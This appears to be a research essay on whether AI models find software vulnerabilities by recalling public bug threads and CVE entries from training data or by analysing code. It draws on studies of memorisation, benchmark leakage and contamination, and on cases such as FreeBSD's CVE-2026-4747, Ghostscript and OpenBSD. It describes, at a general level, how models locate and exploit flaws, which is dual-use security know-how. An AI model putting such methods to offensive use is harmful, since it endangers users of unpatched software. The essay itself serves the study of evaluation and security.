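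Filters for web text can also remove technical discussion. Kandpal and colleagues dropped web pages that contained curly braces, which is a common way to remove stray program code. C, C++ and Java use curly braces constantly, so this filter would remove a bug report that quotes a few lines of C. In any case, the team took web pages only from sites where all the text had an open licence. Lozhkov and colleagues searched existing crawls for pages about code and found mostly blogs, tutorials and documentation. General crawls probably reach some mailing lists and bug trackers, but it is unclear how much of that text survives filtering.

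### What the leading laboratories disclose

Companies with closed models publish much less about their data. In June 2026, Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are two configurations of one model. Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and reports removing duplicates and filtering the data with classifiers. This description is too general to show whether the data includes issue threads.

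The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to let people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, so a company can complete it without distinguishing a project's code from the discussion around it.

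| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl, and datasets on platforms like GitHub and Hugging Face | Common Crawl |
| Software-related content | Code, technical documentation, open-source software | Source code, technical documentation, technical repositories |
| Period of the company's own crawling | March 2024 to July 2026 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
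| Issue threads or code reviews | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The entries come from Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU's template requires companies to list the websites that supplied the most data. But the companies only name kinds of website. OpenAI lists "community and general-interest sites", and Google's summary for Gemma 4 lists educational, government, legal and research sites. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* had already scored Google 0 on explaining how it acquires data.

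Still, the leading models have probably trained on a good deal of public bug discussion. The text is free and in demand for training coding models, two open projects have shown how to collect it, and Anthropic names GitHub as a source of datasets. Companies that want their models to repair software are unlikely to have left out millions of worked examples. But this is an inference about the corpora as a whole, and a filter, a sampling rule or a licence check may have removed any given thread.

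It is just as hard to establish that a thread is absent. Both companies say their crawlers respect robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, so recent crawls should not include bug trackers whose owners have done so. Kandpal and colleagues mention a sharp rise in such requests in mid-2023. But a discussion from one of these trackers may have entered a corpus earlier, or through a copy on another site. Both companies also train on some of their users' conversations, depending on the users' settings, and people often ask chatbots about bugs. If a closed model's output seems to include details of an obscure fault, those details might have come from a source that was never public, which is one more reason to test separately for memorisation.

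The summaries are most useful for their dates. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in the EU on 3 September 2026, and its training data includes material collected as late as 6 August. Claude Opus 5 came out on 23 July 2026, and its training data includes some material from that month. These dates apply only to the newest data, and neither corpus is necessarily complete up to then. Such recent data makes it harder to prove that a model found a flaw without help, because a public description could have entered the corpus only weeks before the model's release.

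## How could a model get from public discussion to a flaw?

During training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more likely. Every document changes the same weights, so the model does not store each discussion thread separately the way a disk stores files. After training, the model may be able to reproduce a given document exactly, or the document may have left no detectable trace.

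A model that learned from the Fernleaf thread might have *verbatim memory* of it, meaning it can repeat the developer's answer word for word. It might retain the fact that long captions crash Fernleaf, but not the wording. Or it might retain nothing about Fernleaf but still have become slightly better at noticing similar mistakes elsewhere. That general skill would be enough for the weak form of the claim, but the strong form requires the model to have retained the wording or the fact.

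### How much text code models can reproduce

Researchers test verbatim memory with *extraction*, in which they give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. They need a model whose training data is public, such as StarCoder2, which BigCode trained on The Stack v2.

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2 models on 1,000 passages of Java code from that corpus, each 300 tokens long. Given the first 250 tokens of a passage, the largest model, with 15 billion weights, produced the last 50 exactly in 54.9% of cases. Given only 100 tokens, it did so in 45.5% of cases, and the smallest model, with 3 billion weights, did so in 38.9%.

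The rates are this high partly because the researchers chose only passages with more than three copies in the corpus. To measure the effect of repetition, they trained the models further with three passes through 20,000 Java files from outside the corpus, and counted how often each passage occurred in those files. The table shows the share of passages that the models could then complete exactly from 100 tokens.

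| Copies of the passage | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 15 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Two | 23.7% | 23.8% | 35.2% |
| Three | 45.1% | 45.0% | 54.4% |
| More than three | 63.1% | 57.8% | 60.9% |

Some of these successes were probably guesses, because Java code is repetitive and the models could complete some of the passages before the further training. That training raised the largest model's score by 5 percentage points for passages with one copy, 28 for those with two and 42 for those with three. The gain was smaller for passages with more than three copies, at 31 points, because the model could already complete 30% of them.

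Repetition probably matters because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction, while training on other text pushes them in other directions. The experiment offers some support for this, since the largest model's score on the original 1,000 passages, again from 100 tokens, fell from 45.5% to 15.5% after the further training.

How often a model reproduces a passage also depends on the kind of text. Before the further training, the largest model reproduced 81% of passages of stored data, such as tables of values, and 76% of software licences, but only 35% of program logic and 30% of documentation. Of these, a developer's explanation of a crash is probably most like documentation.

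The rates for training data in general are far lower. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences they train on. These figures are averages for particular models and extraction methods.

A model can also produce a passage from its training data without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the extreme example of a chatbot asked to repeat a text included in the question. A capable chatbot will do so whether or not it trained on the text. A sound test therefore has to compare the model's success on training passages with its success on similar passages it has never seen.

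### Remembering what code does

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested models before and after training on a particular set of functions (self-contained pieces of a program). They gave the models the opening of each function and some of the code preceding it. The models reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions almost word for word after this training but not before it.

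The researchers then had an AI coding agent run the original functions and the models' versions on the same inputs. Another 0.3% to 3.4% of the models' versions were worded differently from the originals but gave the same results on at least 80% of inputs, again only after the training. One original contained fixed values for particular cities. The model's version had a completely different structure but matched the original on 80% of inputs, while its attempt at the earlier stage never matched.

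Repetition mattered here as well. The Python functions that the largest model reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for ordinary functions. Those it reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 counterparts that did something similar but were written differently, compared with 14. A model may therefore retain an idea after seeing many variations on it, even if no version appears twice. Some of these matches may reflect improved programming ability rather than memory, because the models also learned from a lot of other code between the two stages.

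Varied repetition seems to help with facts too. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first nineteen facts if it had learned each one from varied examples, compared with 2.9% if it had learned each one from a single statement repeated many times.

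### A thread that appears only once

None of these experiments used issue threads, so any conclusion about Fernleaf's thread is an inference. Suppose a corpus contains the thread once and the developers train on the corpus four or five times, as BigCode did for its largest model. Going by the Java passages with one copy, the model would have at most a few per cent chance of reproducing a given part of the thread exactly. The true chance is probably lower, because those models had just been trained on only 20,000 files, while the thread would be among hundreds of billions of tokens. Much larger models may do better. In tests by Meeus and colleagues, a model with 32 billion weights reproduced the behaviour of 20% to 70% more functions than one with 7 billion.

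Exact recall would be of little use to an attacker anyway. In the extraction tests, StarCoder2 was given at least the first 100 tokens of a text, and someone who has the opening of the Fernleaf thread can read the rest online. To help the attacker, the model would have to answer a general question about Fernleaf with the fact that long captions crash the program.

The thread has one advantage here, because two users and a developer describe the same crash in their own words, and the pull request and commit message describe it again. These descriptions provide some variety, but far less than 83 versions would. A recognised vulnerability gets much more, because it may lead to a CVE entry, security advisories, news reports and copies of all these on other sites. Models therefore probably remember well-known flaws best and obscure, unrecognised ones worst, including most of the 52 that the expert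 found in gRPC's tracker.

The corpus will often not contain the bug. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, looked for 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their fixes in The Stack v2. They found neither the faulty nor the corrected code for 67% of the bugs.

### Four routes

The table sets out four ways public discussion could lead a model to a flaw, including remembering a thread, with an example of each from the Fernleaf story.

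| Route | What it would look like | Must the model remember this flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a specific flaw | Without seeing any code, a model answers a question about Fernleaf's February version by pointing to the captions | Yes |
| Recognising a known flaw in copied code | A model sees Fernleaf's old caption code in another program and identifies it as faulty | Yes, from any description of it |
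| Applying a general pattern | A model reads a program that nobody has discussed and notices that it never checks the length of a text | No |
| Reading the public record during the task | A model reads the March commit about captions and finds the same mistake in Fernleaf's album titles | No |

### Recalling a specific flaw

No published experiment appears to show a model revealing an exploitable vulnerability that it memorized from a specific issue thread. The closest evidence concerns ordinary bugs. *SWE-bench Verified* tests models on 500 programming problems, each based on a GitHub issue that developers resolved. The model receives the issue and has to write a fix, and the original pull request serves as the reference solution.

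OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized problems from this benchmark. GPT-5, which had the solutions, questioned each model over 15 turns, and OpenAI checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models sometimes reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Given only a problem's reference number, Gemini 3 Flash described a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that let usernames end in a line break. It also gave the correction and the line numbers.

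A model can bring up such memories without being asked. While working on another Django problem, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a setting introduced in a later version of Django. The problem description did not specify this setting, but the tests required it.

Leading models can therefore retain individual bugs and their fixes, though OpenAI doesn't report how many of the benchmark's 500 problems each model remembered. These bug reports are far from typical, because people have used and discussed the benchmark and its projects so widely that a training corpus may well contain the reports many times. On a different set of problems, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found far fewer and milder cases of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

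Two tests on known vulnerabilities found little sign of memorisation, though both have weaknesses. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, reasoned that if small changes to a question make a model's performance collapse, the model had probably memorised the original. They gave eight open code models questions from CVEFixes, a collection of known vulnerabilities and their fixes. The models' sensitivity to such changes stayed below 0.1, compared with as much as 0.8 on some programming exercises. The researchers suggest that the models learned general lessons from the vulnerabilities. But the models may have done poorly on the original CVEFixes questions, which would have left their performance little room to fall.

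In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) showed models the code of 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities before and after the fix. The models did no better on vulnerabilities that could have been in their training data. But the best model was right only 52.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so there was little success that could be explained by memory. The models the researchers trained further had 4 to 32 billion weights, and the result probably does not carry over to today's leading models.

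### Recognising a known flaw in copied code

Programmers often copy code from other projects along with its faults, as happened with a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A model that has learned about a flaw in one program may recognise the same code in another. It does not have to remember any particular thread, and repetition helps it, because a widely copied flaw appears many times in the training data.

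Outdated copies of files are common in training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite Jahanshahi and Mockus's finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 have newer versions, and that about 17% of those newer versions are bug fixes. That would mean about 3% of all the files are missing a bug fix that somebody has already written.

A flaw can persist in this way for well over a decade, even if people have pointed it out. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traced a short piece of code for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript programs on servers. The code makes the files in one folder available on the web, but a mistake lets visitors read files outside that folder.

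The oldest copy the researchers found dates from 2010. In 2012 a developer commented that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but a third tested the code and called it safe. Somebody raised it again in 2018, and another developer insisted that there was no problem. The researchers think the tests misled people because browsers and other common tools tidy up a web address before sending it, so the attack seemed to fail. Several people recognised this flaw but other developers did not believe them, whereas Fernleaf's flaw stayed hidden because nobody recognised it.

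Meanwhile the code spread to a community-written page of Mozilla's developer documentation, where it stayed until 2022, and to several programming courses. It also reached Stack Overflow, where one question containing it had more than 758,000 views. Akhoundali and colleagues later confirmed that the flaw was exploitable in 1,756 projects on GitHub, with a median severity of 9.1 out of 10. They gave 464 projects full details and a fix, and 63 repaired the flaw. They did not notify most of the unpopular or abandoned projects.

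The researchers also asked several chatbots to write a file server of this kind, and 76 of the 80 answers contained the flaw. When they asked the chatbots to make the code secure, 42 of the 80 revised versions were still vulnerable. When they asked for secure code from the start, 56 of 80 were vulnerable. The chatbots included GPT-3.5, so these rates are out of date. The results suggest that the models had learned the faulty code from its many copies, and that the few warnings published beside it had made little difference.

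A model that writes a flaw may still be able to recognise it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave several small models the code leading up to a one-line bug, and the models wrote the faulty line more often than the corrected one. They did so most often when The Stack v2 contained only the faulty line. The researchers also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two lines. One measure, based on each line's least likely token, favoured the corrected line in 77% to 79% of the cases where the corpus contained only the faulty one, but several other measures mostly favoured the faulty line. Akhoundali and colleagues did not ask their chatbots to review the insecure file server, so it is unclear whether the chatbots would have spotted the problem.

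### Applying a general pattern

There is better evidence that models can apply general lessons to code that nobody has discussed. The US defence research agency DARPA held the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The organisers planted flaws for the competition, so the systems are unlikely to have recalled them from public threads. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, published by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the finalists' systems detected 86% of the planted flaws in the final round, up from 37% a year earlier.

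Another approach is to test models on recent vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) did this with GPT-4, using flaws from 2024 and 2025. Without further training or examples, the model was barely better than chance at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.58 after further training on an earlier collection of vulnerabilities and with a few examples in the question. The researchers conclude that the model had done more than memorise. That is plausible, although a flaw catalogued in 2024 may have appeared in a public bug report years earlier.

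Anthropic's researchers described cases from real software in February 2026, when the company released Claude Opus 4.6. In one, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had the model examine OpenSC, a program for handling smart-card data. The model searched for functions that programmers often use unsafely, and found a place where OpenSC joined several pieces of text without checking that the result would fit. This is much like Fernleaf's mistake with captions. Automated testing had rarely reached that line of OpenSC's code because many conditions had to hold first.

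Another flaw, in the GIF-handling library CGIF, required more understanding to find. The library relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. Claude worked out how GIF compression could produce output larger than its input, which would overflow the memory that CGIF had set aside. The maintainers have fixed both flaws. Nothing in the published account suggests that Claude had seen a description of either one, but the account does not rule this out.

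A model's knowledge of faults can also be superficial. In *SoK*, a survey of 149 papers on AI and code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities often drops sharply when code is rewritten without changing what it does. Even renaming the variables can be enough, though this should make no difference to a model that understands the flaw.

There is also no sharp boundary between general skill and memory. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites a finding that models rely on memory for factual questions and more on generalisation for reasoning, but it also reports clear signs of memorisation in reasoning tasks.

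### Reading the public record during the task

A model can also read a bug thread while it works, so it doesn't need to remember it from training. This means it can use threads that were too short for BigCode's filters, belonged to a project with the wrong licence or appeared after its knowledge cutoff. The model only has to find the thread and know enough about software to understand what the text implies.

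This happened with Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. Carlini and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated computer with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it standard programming tools, including some for finding bugs, but no special instructions on how to use them.

The model first tried *fuzzing* Ghostscript, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. This found nothing significant, and analysing the code directly also failed. The model then searched the project's commit history and quickly found a past security change. It read the code to understand what the change had fixed, then checked other places where Ghostscript called the same function, in case the developers had left a similar flaw unfixed. It found one, which security researchers call a *variant* of the known flaw, and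 soon produced a proof of concept, a file that made Ghostscript crash.

Claude may well have trained on some of Ghostscript's history, since the project is old and public. But it first tried fuzzing and reading the code, which it probably would not have done if it had remembered the flaw. Its training gave it a more general ability to see that an old commit concerned security and to work out what would go wrong where the fix was missing.

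In this case, unlike Fernleaf's, the model started from a change that it could identify as a security fix, so it did not have to find a vulnerability in a discussion that everyone had taken to be about an ordinary bug. This is also a single case, one of three examples that Anthropic chose from more than 500 serious vulnerabilities that its researchers had found with Claude and confirmed. Carlini and colleagues mention looking for variants of past fixes as one of the model's methods, but do not say how many of the 500 it found that way.

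Ghostscript's maintainers fixed the second flaw in the project's public code. On 20 February, Malcolm (2026) pointed out in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a message to a security mailing list, that none of the three flaws in Anthropic's post appeared to have a CVE. The latest Ghostscript release at the time, from September 2025, did not include the fix. Anyone could study the fix or try to build an attack from it, but people who relied on official releases did not yet have a corrected version to install.

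## Do models remember these flaws or work them out?

When a model finds a flaw that nobody had reported, it may have worked the flaw out from the code or drawn on something in its training data. Carlini and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by testing Claude Mythos Preview on zero-days. They write that a test on known vulnerabilities is hard to interpret because the model may remember the answer, and they argue that finding a zero-day must therefore be a genuine discovery.

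That argument fails if the training data contains an old crash report about the flaw. It can also fail without one, because a program's maintainers may not know about a flaw in their code even when the CVE list contains the same flaw in another program. Suppose Fernleaf's developers had copied their caption code from an older program, whose developers later found and fixed the mistake. Fernleaf's flaw would still be a zero-day, but a model could have learned about it from the older program's CVE entry. Something very similar happened with one of the flaws Anthropic used to introduce Mythos Preview.

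### A flaw that Kerberos had already fixed

CVE-2026-4747, a vulnerability in FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network, is a missing length check much like the one in Fernleaf. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the 17-year-old flaw after several hours of scanning hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel, without human help after the initial request. FreeBSD published a fix on 26 March 2026.

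The security company Rival Security then showed that nearly identical code in MIT Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity over a network, once had the same flaw. The Kerberos developers fixed that flaw, listed as CVE-2007-3999, in 2007. FreeBSD and Kerberos both inherited the code from the University of Michigan, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026). FreeBSD imported its copy in 2008 without the fix.

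The post concludes, without testing the claim, that the model's discovery was "actually just retrieval". The training corpus very probably contained the 2007 fix, since Kerberos is an old and widely used open-source project, but a model doesn't always retain the text it trains on, or use what it retains. Anthropic's account of the discovery does not mention Kerberos.

The blog also reports an email in which Carlini described the search. Carlini had built a system for finding vulnerabilities in Linux, replaced Linux with FreeBSD, and ran it. The model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. If this is right, nobody directed the model to the Kerberos case, but it could still have remembered the case.

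### Recall, recognition and analysis

The table sets out three explanations for the find and what each would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | What the model would have used | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the old case | Its memory of the Kerberos flaw or the 2007 fix | The model finds the flaw much less often if its training data did not include that material |
| Recognition of a common error | Many examples of missing length checks in other programs | The model spots the error in unrelated code too, but raises false alarms about code that only looks similar |
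| Analysis of this code | The sizes and limits in FreeBSD's own code | The model gets the sizes right and stops reporting the flaw once someone has fixed it |

More than one explanation may be true. A human expert would probably recognise the suspicious copying of data at a glance, then work out whether the data could be too long. A model could do the same, and remembering Kerberos could have helped it decide where to look.

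The strong form of the claim about bug discussions concerns flaws that people described without recognising them as vulnerabilities. Even if recall explains the model's finding, it would not prove this form of the claim, because the model would have matched copied code to CVE-2007-3999, a recognised vulnerability with a public entry.

The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the Kerberos material, then compare how often each finds the FreeBSD flaw. Only the developer could do this, and training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. Searching the training data for the old CVE and the corrected Kerberos code would be much cheaper. If neither was there, recall would be very unlikely, but finding both wouldn't show whether the model had remembered the flaw or worked it out.

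The model's written reasoning would also help if it mentioned Kerberos, but the lack of a mention would prove little, because a model may rely on memory without its reasoning showing it. Researchers could also rewrite the FreeBSD function to look different but keep its flaw, as Djiré and colleagues did with other known vulnerabilities. A model that depended on remembering the Kerberos code should then do worse. No such evidence appears to be public for CVE-2026-4747.

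### How much code did the smaller models get?

In a widely cited test described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the vulnerable FreeBSD function to eight much cheaper models, and all eight also found the missing check. Fort founded AISLE, whose own system finds vulnerabilities using various models, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that the model matters less than the system around it.

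Only some of the eight are small open-weight models, although people often describe them all that way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is not open-weight, meaning that its weights can't be downloaded by anyone who wants them. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, although it uses only 37 billion at a time. Some of the others are small, such as GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time.

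More importantly, each model received only the one function and was told that it handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the length. Mythos Preview had to find the function among hundreds of files. A commenter on the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that this made the smaller models' task much easier. Fort acknowledges that the test does not show that these models could find the flaw on their own.

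A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the corrected function. Fort ran six of the models on both versions, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable version, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Fort suspects the prompt encouraged the models to find something.

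This is what we would expect if models relied on recognition and did little analysis. The corrected function still copies variable-length data from a network message, so it still looks dangerous. A model has to follow the new check to see that the copying is now safe.

Another of Fort's tests supports the same conclusion. More than 25 models examined a short program that appears to contain a textbook vulnerability but discards the dangerous input before using it. The program comes from a well-known public collection, and Fort thinks large models have almost certainly trained on it. Even so, many of the leading models, including every Claude model tested up to Opus 4.5, called the program vulnerable, apparently because they matched it to a familiar error.

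*Beyond True or False* (2026) evaluated ten models and also found that correct verdicts often came with faulty explanations. A yes-or-no answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has analysed the code. Models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% for detecting vulnerabilities, but the scores fell to between 29% and 50% when the researchers also required sound reasoning. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, detected over 80% of the vulnerabilities but explained fewer than 10% correctly.

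Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, used the whole 1,653-line file. An automated scanner gave the models examples of common errors and had them review their findings several times. Each model examined both versions of the file three times.

| Model | Found the flaw | Raised no false alarm about the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
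| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20B flagged the corrected function all three times in the earlier test, but with the scanner it raised no false alarms about the corrected code. So its earlier mistakes were at least partly due to how Fort set up the test.

Fort then had GPT-5.4-nano scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's review. The AISLE team looked closely at the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team treated as a new finding. When Fort gave the relevant file to all six models, each found the error in at least two of three runs. This is better evidence against recall than the original test, because there was no known earlier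 case for the models to remember. Given the Kerberos case, though, it would be worth checking whether another program once had the same error.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar tried a search of intermediate size, running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both models easily found the flaw when given only the file that contained it, but neither reported it in the first run on all 50 files. GPT-OSS-20b judged the flaw genuine in only one of three reviews, so the scanner dropped it.

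Gemma described a length check that was not in the code and wrongly concluded that the copying was safe. Correct code would contain a check like this, which may be why Gemma described one. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of that file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans. GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeated reviews.

The bigger problem was false alarms. Gemma's first run produced 30 supposed vulnerabilities. When clearbluejar checked them all, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to CVE-2026-4747. Anyone using this output would have needed to know which findings to trust.

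Given these tests together, recall of the Kerberos case isn't needed to explain how models spot the missing check. Models can recognise the error when given the right code, and sometimes when searching a whole kernel. But the smaller models may also have been trained on the Kerberos fix, so their success doesn't rule out recall.

### Flaws newer than the training data

Researchers usually separate memory from analysis by testing a model only on flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff. Some have done this with recent Windows flaws. If the dates are right, the model cannot have learned the answer from a CVE entry or a news report.

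It is often hard to be sure that a flaw became public after a model's training cutoff. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used vulnerabilities in website plugins that became public between 15 September and 27 October 2025. The researchers assumed that the models' cutoffs were in the first half of 2025 but could not confirm this. They noted that one of the flaws disclosed on 15 September was missed by every model, though a model whose training data included the disclosures would probably have found it. This is weak evidence, because a model that failed to remember one flaw may still have remembered others.

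Strict date limits also leave little to test on. *VULPO* (2025) used only fixes made after the cutoffs of all the models it compared, which left 31 vulnerabilities and their fixes.

A more informative design compares flaws from before and after the cutoff. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an AI system on 100 publicly known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. The system had no internet access and had to produce a working demonstration of each flaw. Fifty-eight of the fixes dated from before its cutoff of 30 September 2024 and 42 from after it. The system succeeded on 28 of the older flaws (48%) at a medium effort setting and 34 (59%) at a higher one. The researchers concluded that its success did not depend on the cutoff.

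They also checked that both groups contained about the same share of race conditions, which were harder for the system. But with groups of this size, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could be due to chance, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from memory. The system also worked from the published fixes, so it had less to remember.

The cutoff can also mislead in the other direction. Researchers often call a test item "contaminated" if it is old enough to have been in the training data, but it may have given the model nothing useful to learn. Zibaeirad and Vieira found that 84% of their contaminated Linux samples offered nothing usable to memorise, because the earlier datasets lacked the vulnerable function or matched it to the wrong entry. A model that does no better on contaminated samples may never have had the relevant information.

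*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", describes a small test in which other models looked for nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All nine were believed to be newer than every model's training data. Each model received the project's code and the name of the file to examine, but no description of the flaw. The blogger removed the project's history so that the models could not easily look up the fix.

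The best models, GPT-5.5, MiMo and a version of Gemma 4, found four of the nine flaws. Gemma got some extra attempts because its software kept crashing. But several models could identify every flaw when the blogger told them where it was and what to look for. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the flaws, a step that Fort's first test had skipped.

The blogger cautions that each model had only one run per flaw, so a second run could have changed the ranking. The models also had internet access and could have looked up the answers, though the blogger saw no sign that they did. The selection was unfavourable to the models, since it included only flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The result is still some evidence that models can find flaws without remembering a CVE entry.

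All these tests use the date of the official disclosure or the fix, but people may have discussed the fault in public long before then, as with Fernleaf. This limitation matters a great deal for untracked vulnerabilities. To rule out earlier discussion, researchers would have to find out when the symptom was first described in public, and none of these tests appears to include that step.

### Looking for the answers in the corpus

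If the training data is public, researchers don't need to rely on dates. They can check whether the data contains the test items, a problem called *leakage*. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) checked 83 collections of software tasks against the training data of StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2.

An automated tool looked for near-copies of the tasks in the training data, making about 1.7 trillion comparisons. Eight annotators with programming experience then reviewed the suspected matches, with two people judging each one, and rejected about 72%. On average, 4.8% of the tasks in a Python collection had leaked, 2.8% in a Java collection and 0.7% in a C or C++ collection.

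Leakage varied widely between benchmarks. All 40 tasks in QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with bugs, had leaked because StarCoder's corpus contained a copy of the whole collection. In SWE-bench Verified, 53 of 500 tasks had leaked, which the researchers attribute to GitHub issues in the training data. The vulnerability collections had very little leakage: 4 of about 4,600 samples in D2A, 7 of about 2,730 in Devign and none of the 100 in VulnPatchPairs.

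Zhou and colleagues also measured how much leakage helped. A StarCoder model with 7 billion weights solved 4.4% of the leaked problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, compared with 0.9% of the others. At most 108 problems had leaked, so the model solved about five of them at most. Exercises that many people have copied may also be easier than the rest. Still, the model failed on more than 95% of the leaked problems, so having trained on the answer was usually not enough to solve the problem.

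The low figures for vulnerability collections are reassuring about those tests, but they are weak evidence that the training data lacks discussions of the same bugs. The tool searched for text that closely resembled the test item. If the item is vulnerable code and the corpus contains a thread explaining the flaw in ordinary English, the two share hardly any words, and the tool would report no leakage. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that leakage remains difficult to detect without access to the training data, which is unavailable for the closed models that find the most vulnerabilities.

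Researchers can also compare how a model handles text it has and has not trained on. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did this by comparing the probabilities of the faulty and corrected lines in the Java bugs they studied. The Stack v2 contained both lines for 13% of the bugs, only the corrected line for 14%, only the faulty one for 7% and neither for the rest.

Models favoured the corrected line in 76% to 79% of cases when the corpus contained neither version, as measured by each line's least likely token. When the corpus contained only the corrected line, the share was lower, at 68% to 72%. Training on the corrected line gave the models no advantage by this measure, which suggests that they had learned more generally what correct code looks like.

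By average token probability, however, the 7-billion-weight version of StarCoder2 leaned towards whichever line it had trained on. It favoured the corrected line in 60% of cases when the corpus had only that line, but in 38% when the corpus had only the faulty one. So the same model can show signs of both general knowledge and memory, depending on which measure researchers use. The comparison covered only small models and code, and nobody seems to have done it for issue threads.

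### Signs of memory and signs of analysis

The clearest evidence that Mythos Preview uses specific memories is in a footnote to Anthropic's post. When Carlini and colleagues asked the model to exploit a set of known Linux kernel vulnerabilities, in a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086, it referred to walkthroughs that other people had already published. The model presumably remembered the walkthroughs, since the researchers' usual set-up for finding flaws has no internet access.

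These were catalogued vulnerabilities with detailed public explanations, the kind of material models remember best. Carlini and colleagues don't think memory explains the model's exploits in general, because its exploits for known flaws were about as sophisticated as those for new ones. But they do list "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the reasons language models are so good at this work, along with intelligence and thoroughness. They add that most human experts also reuse known types of flaw.

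The best evidence that models work flaws out rather than remember them comes from flaws that ordinary users would never have noticed. The oldest one Carlini and colleagues describe was in a feature that OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, added in 1998 to track which parts of a network transmission have arrived. The code checked one end of a range of numbers but not the other, which was normally harmless. A second mistake elsewhere could crash the machine, but only if a number met two conditions that appeared to contradict each other. Mythos Preview worked out that the missing check allowed a number so extreme that the computer's arithmetic gave the wrong answer to both comparisons.

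Normal network traffic would never contain such a number, so users wouldn't have seen the crash, and a thread like Fernleaf's probably never existed. A specialist might have noticed the mistake without publishing an exploit, or another system might have had a similar flaw, but the model would still have needed to combine several facts about OpenBSD's code.

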